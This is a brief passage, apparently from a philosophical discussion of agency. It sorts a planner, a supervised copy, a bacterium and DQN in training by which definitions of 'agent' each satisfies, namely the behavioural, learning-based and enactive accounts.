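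The planner and the supervised copy are also hard to classify, because each can play as well as a learner without having learned from the results of its own moves. They count as agents under definitions based on behaviour, but not under those that require this kind of learning. The bacterium has needs of its own but doesn't learn to meet them, so it counts as an agent under the enactive account but not under the other strict definitions. DQN in training counts as an agent under every account except the enactive one.
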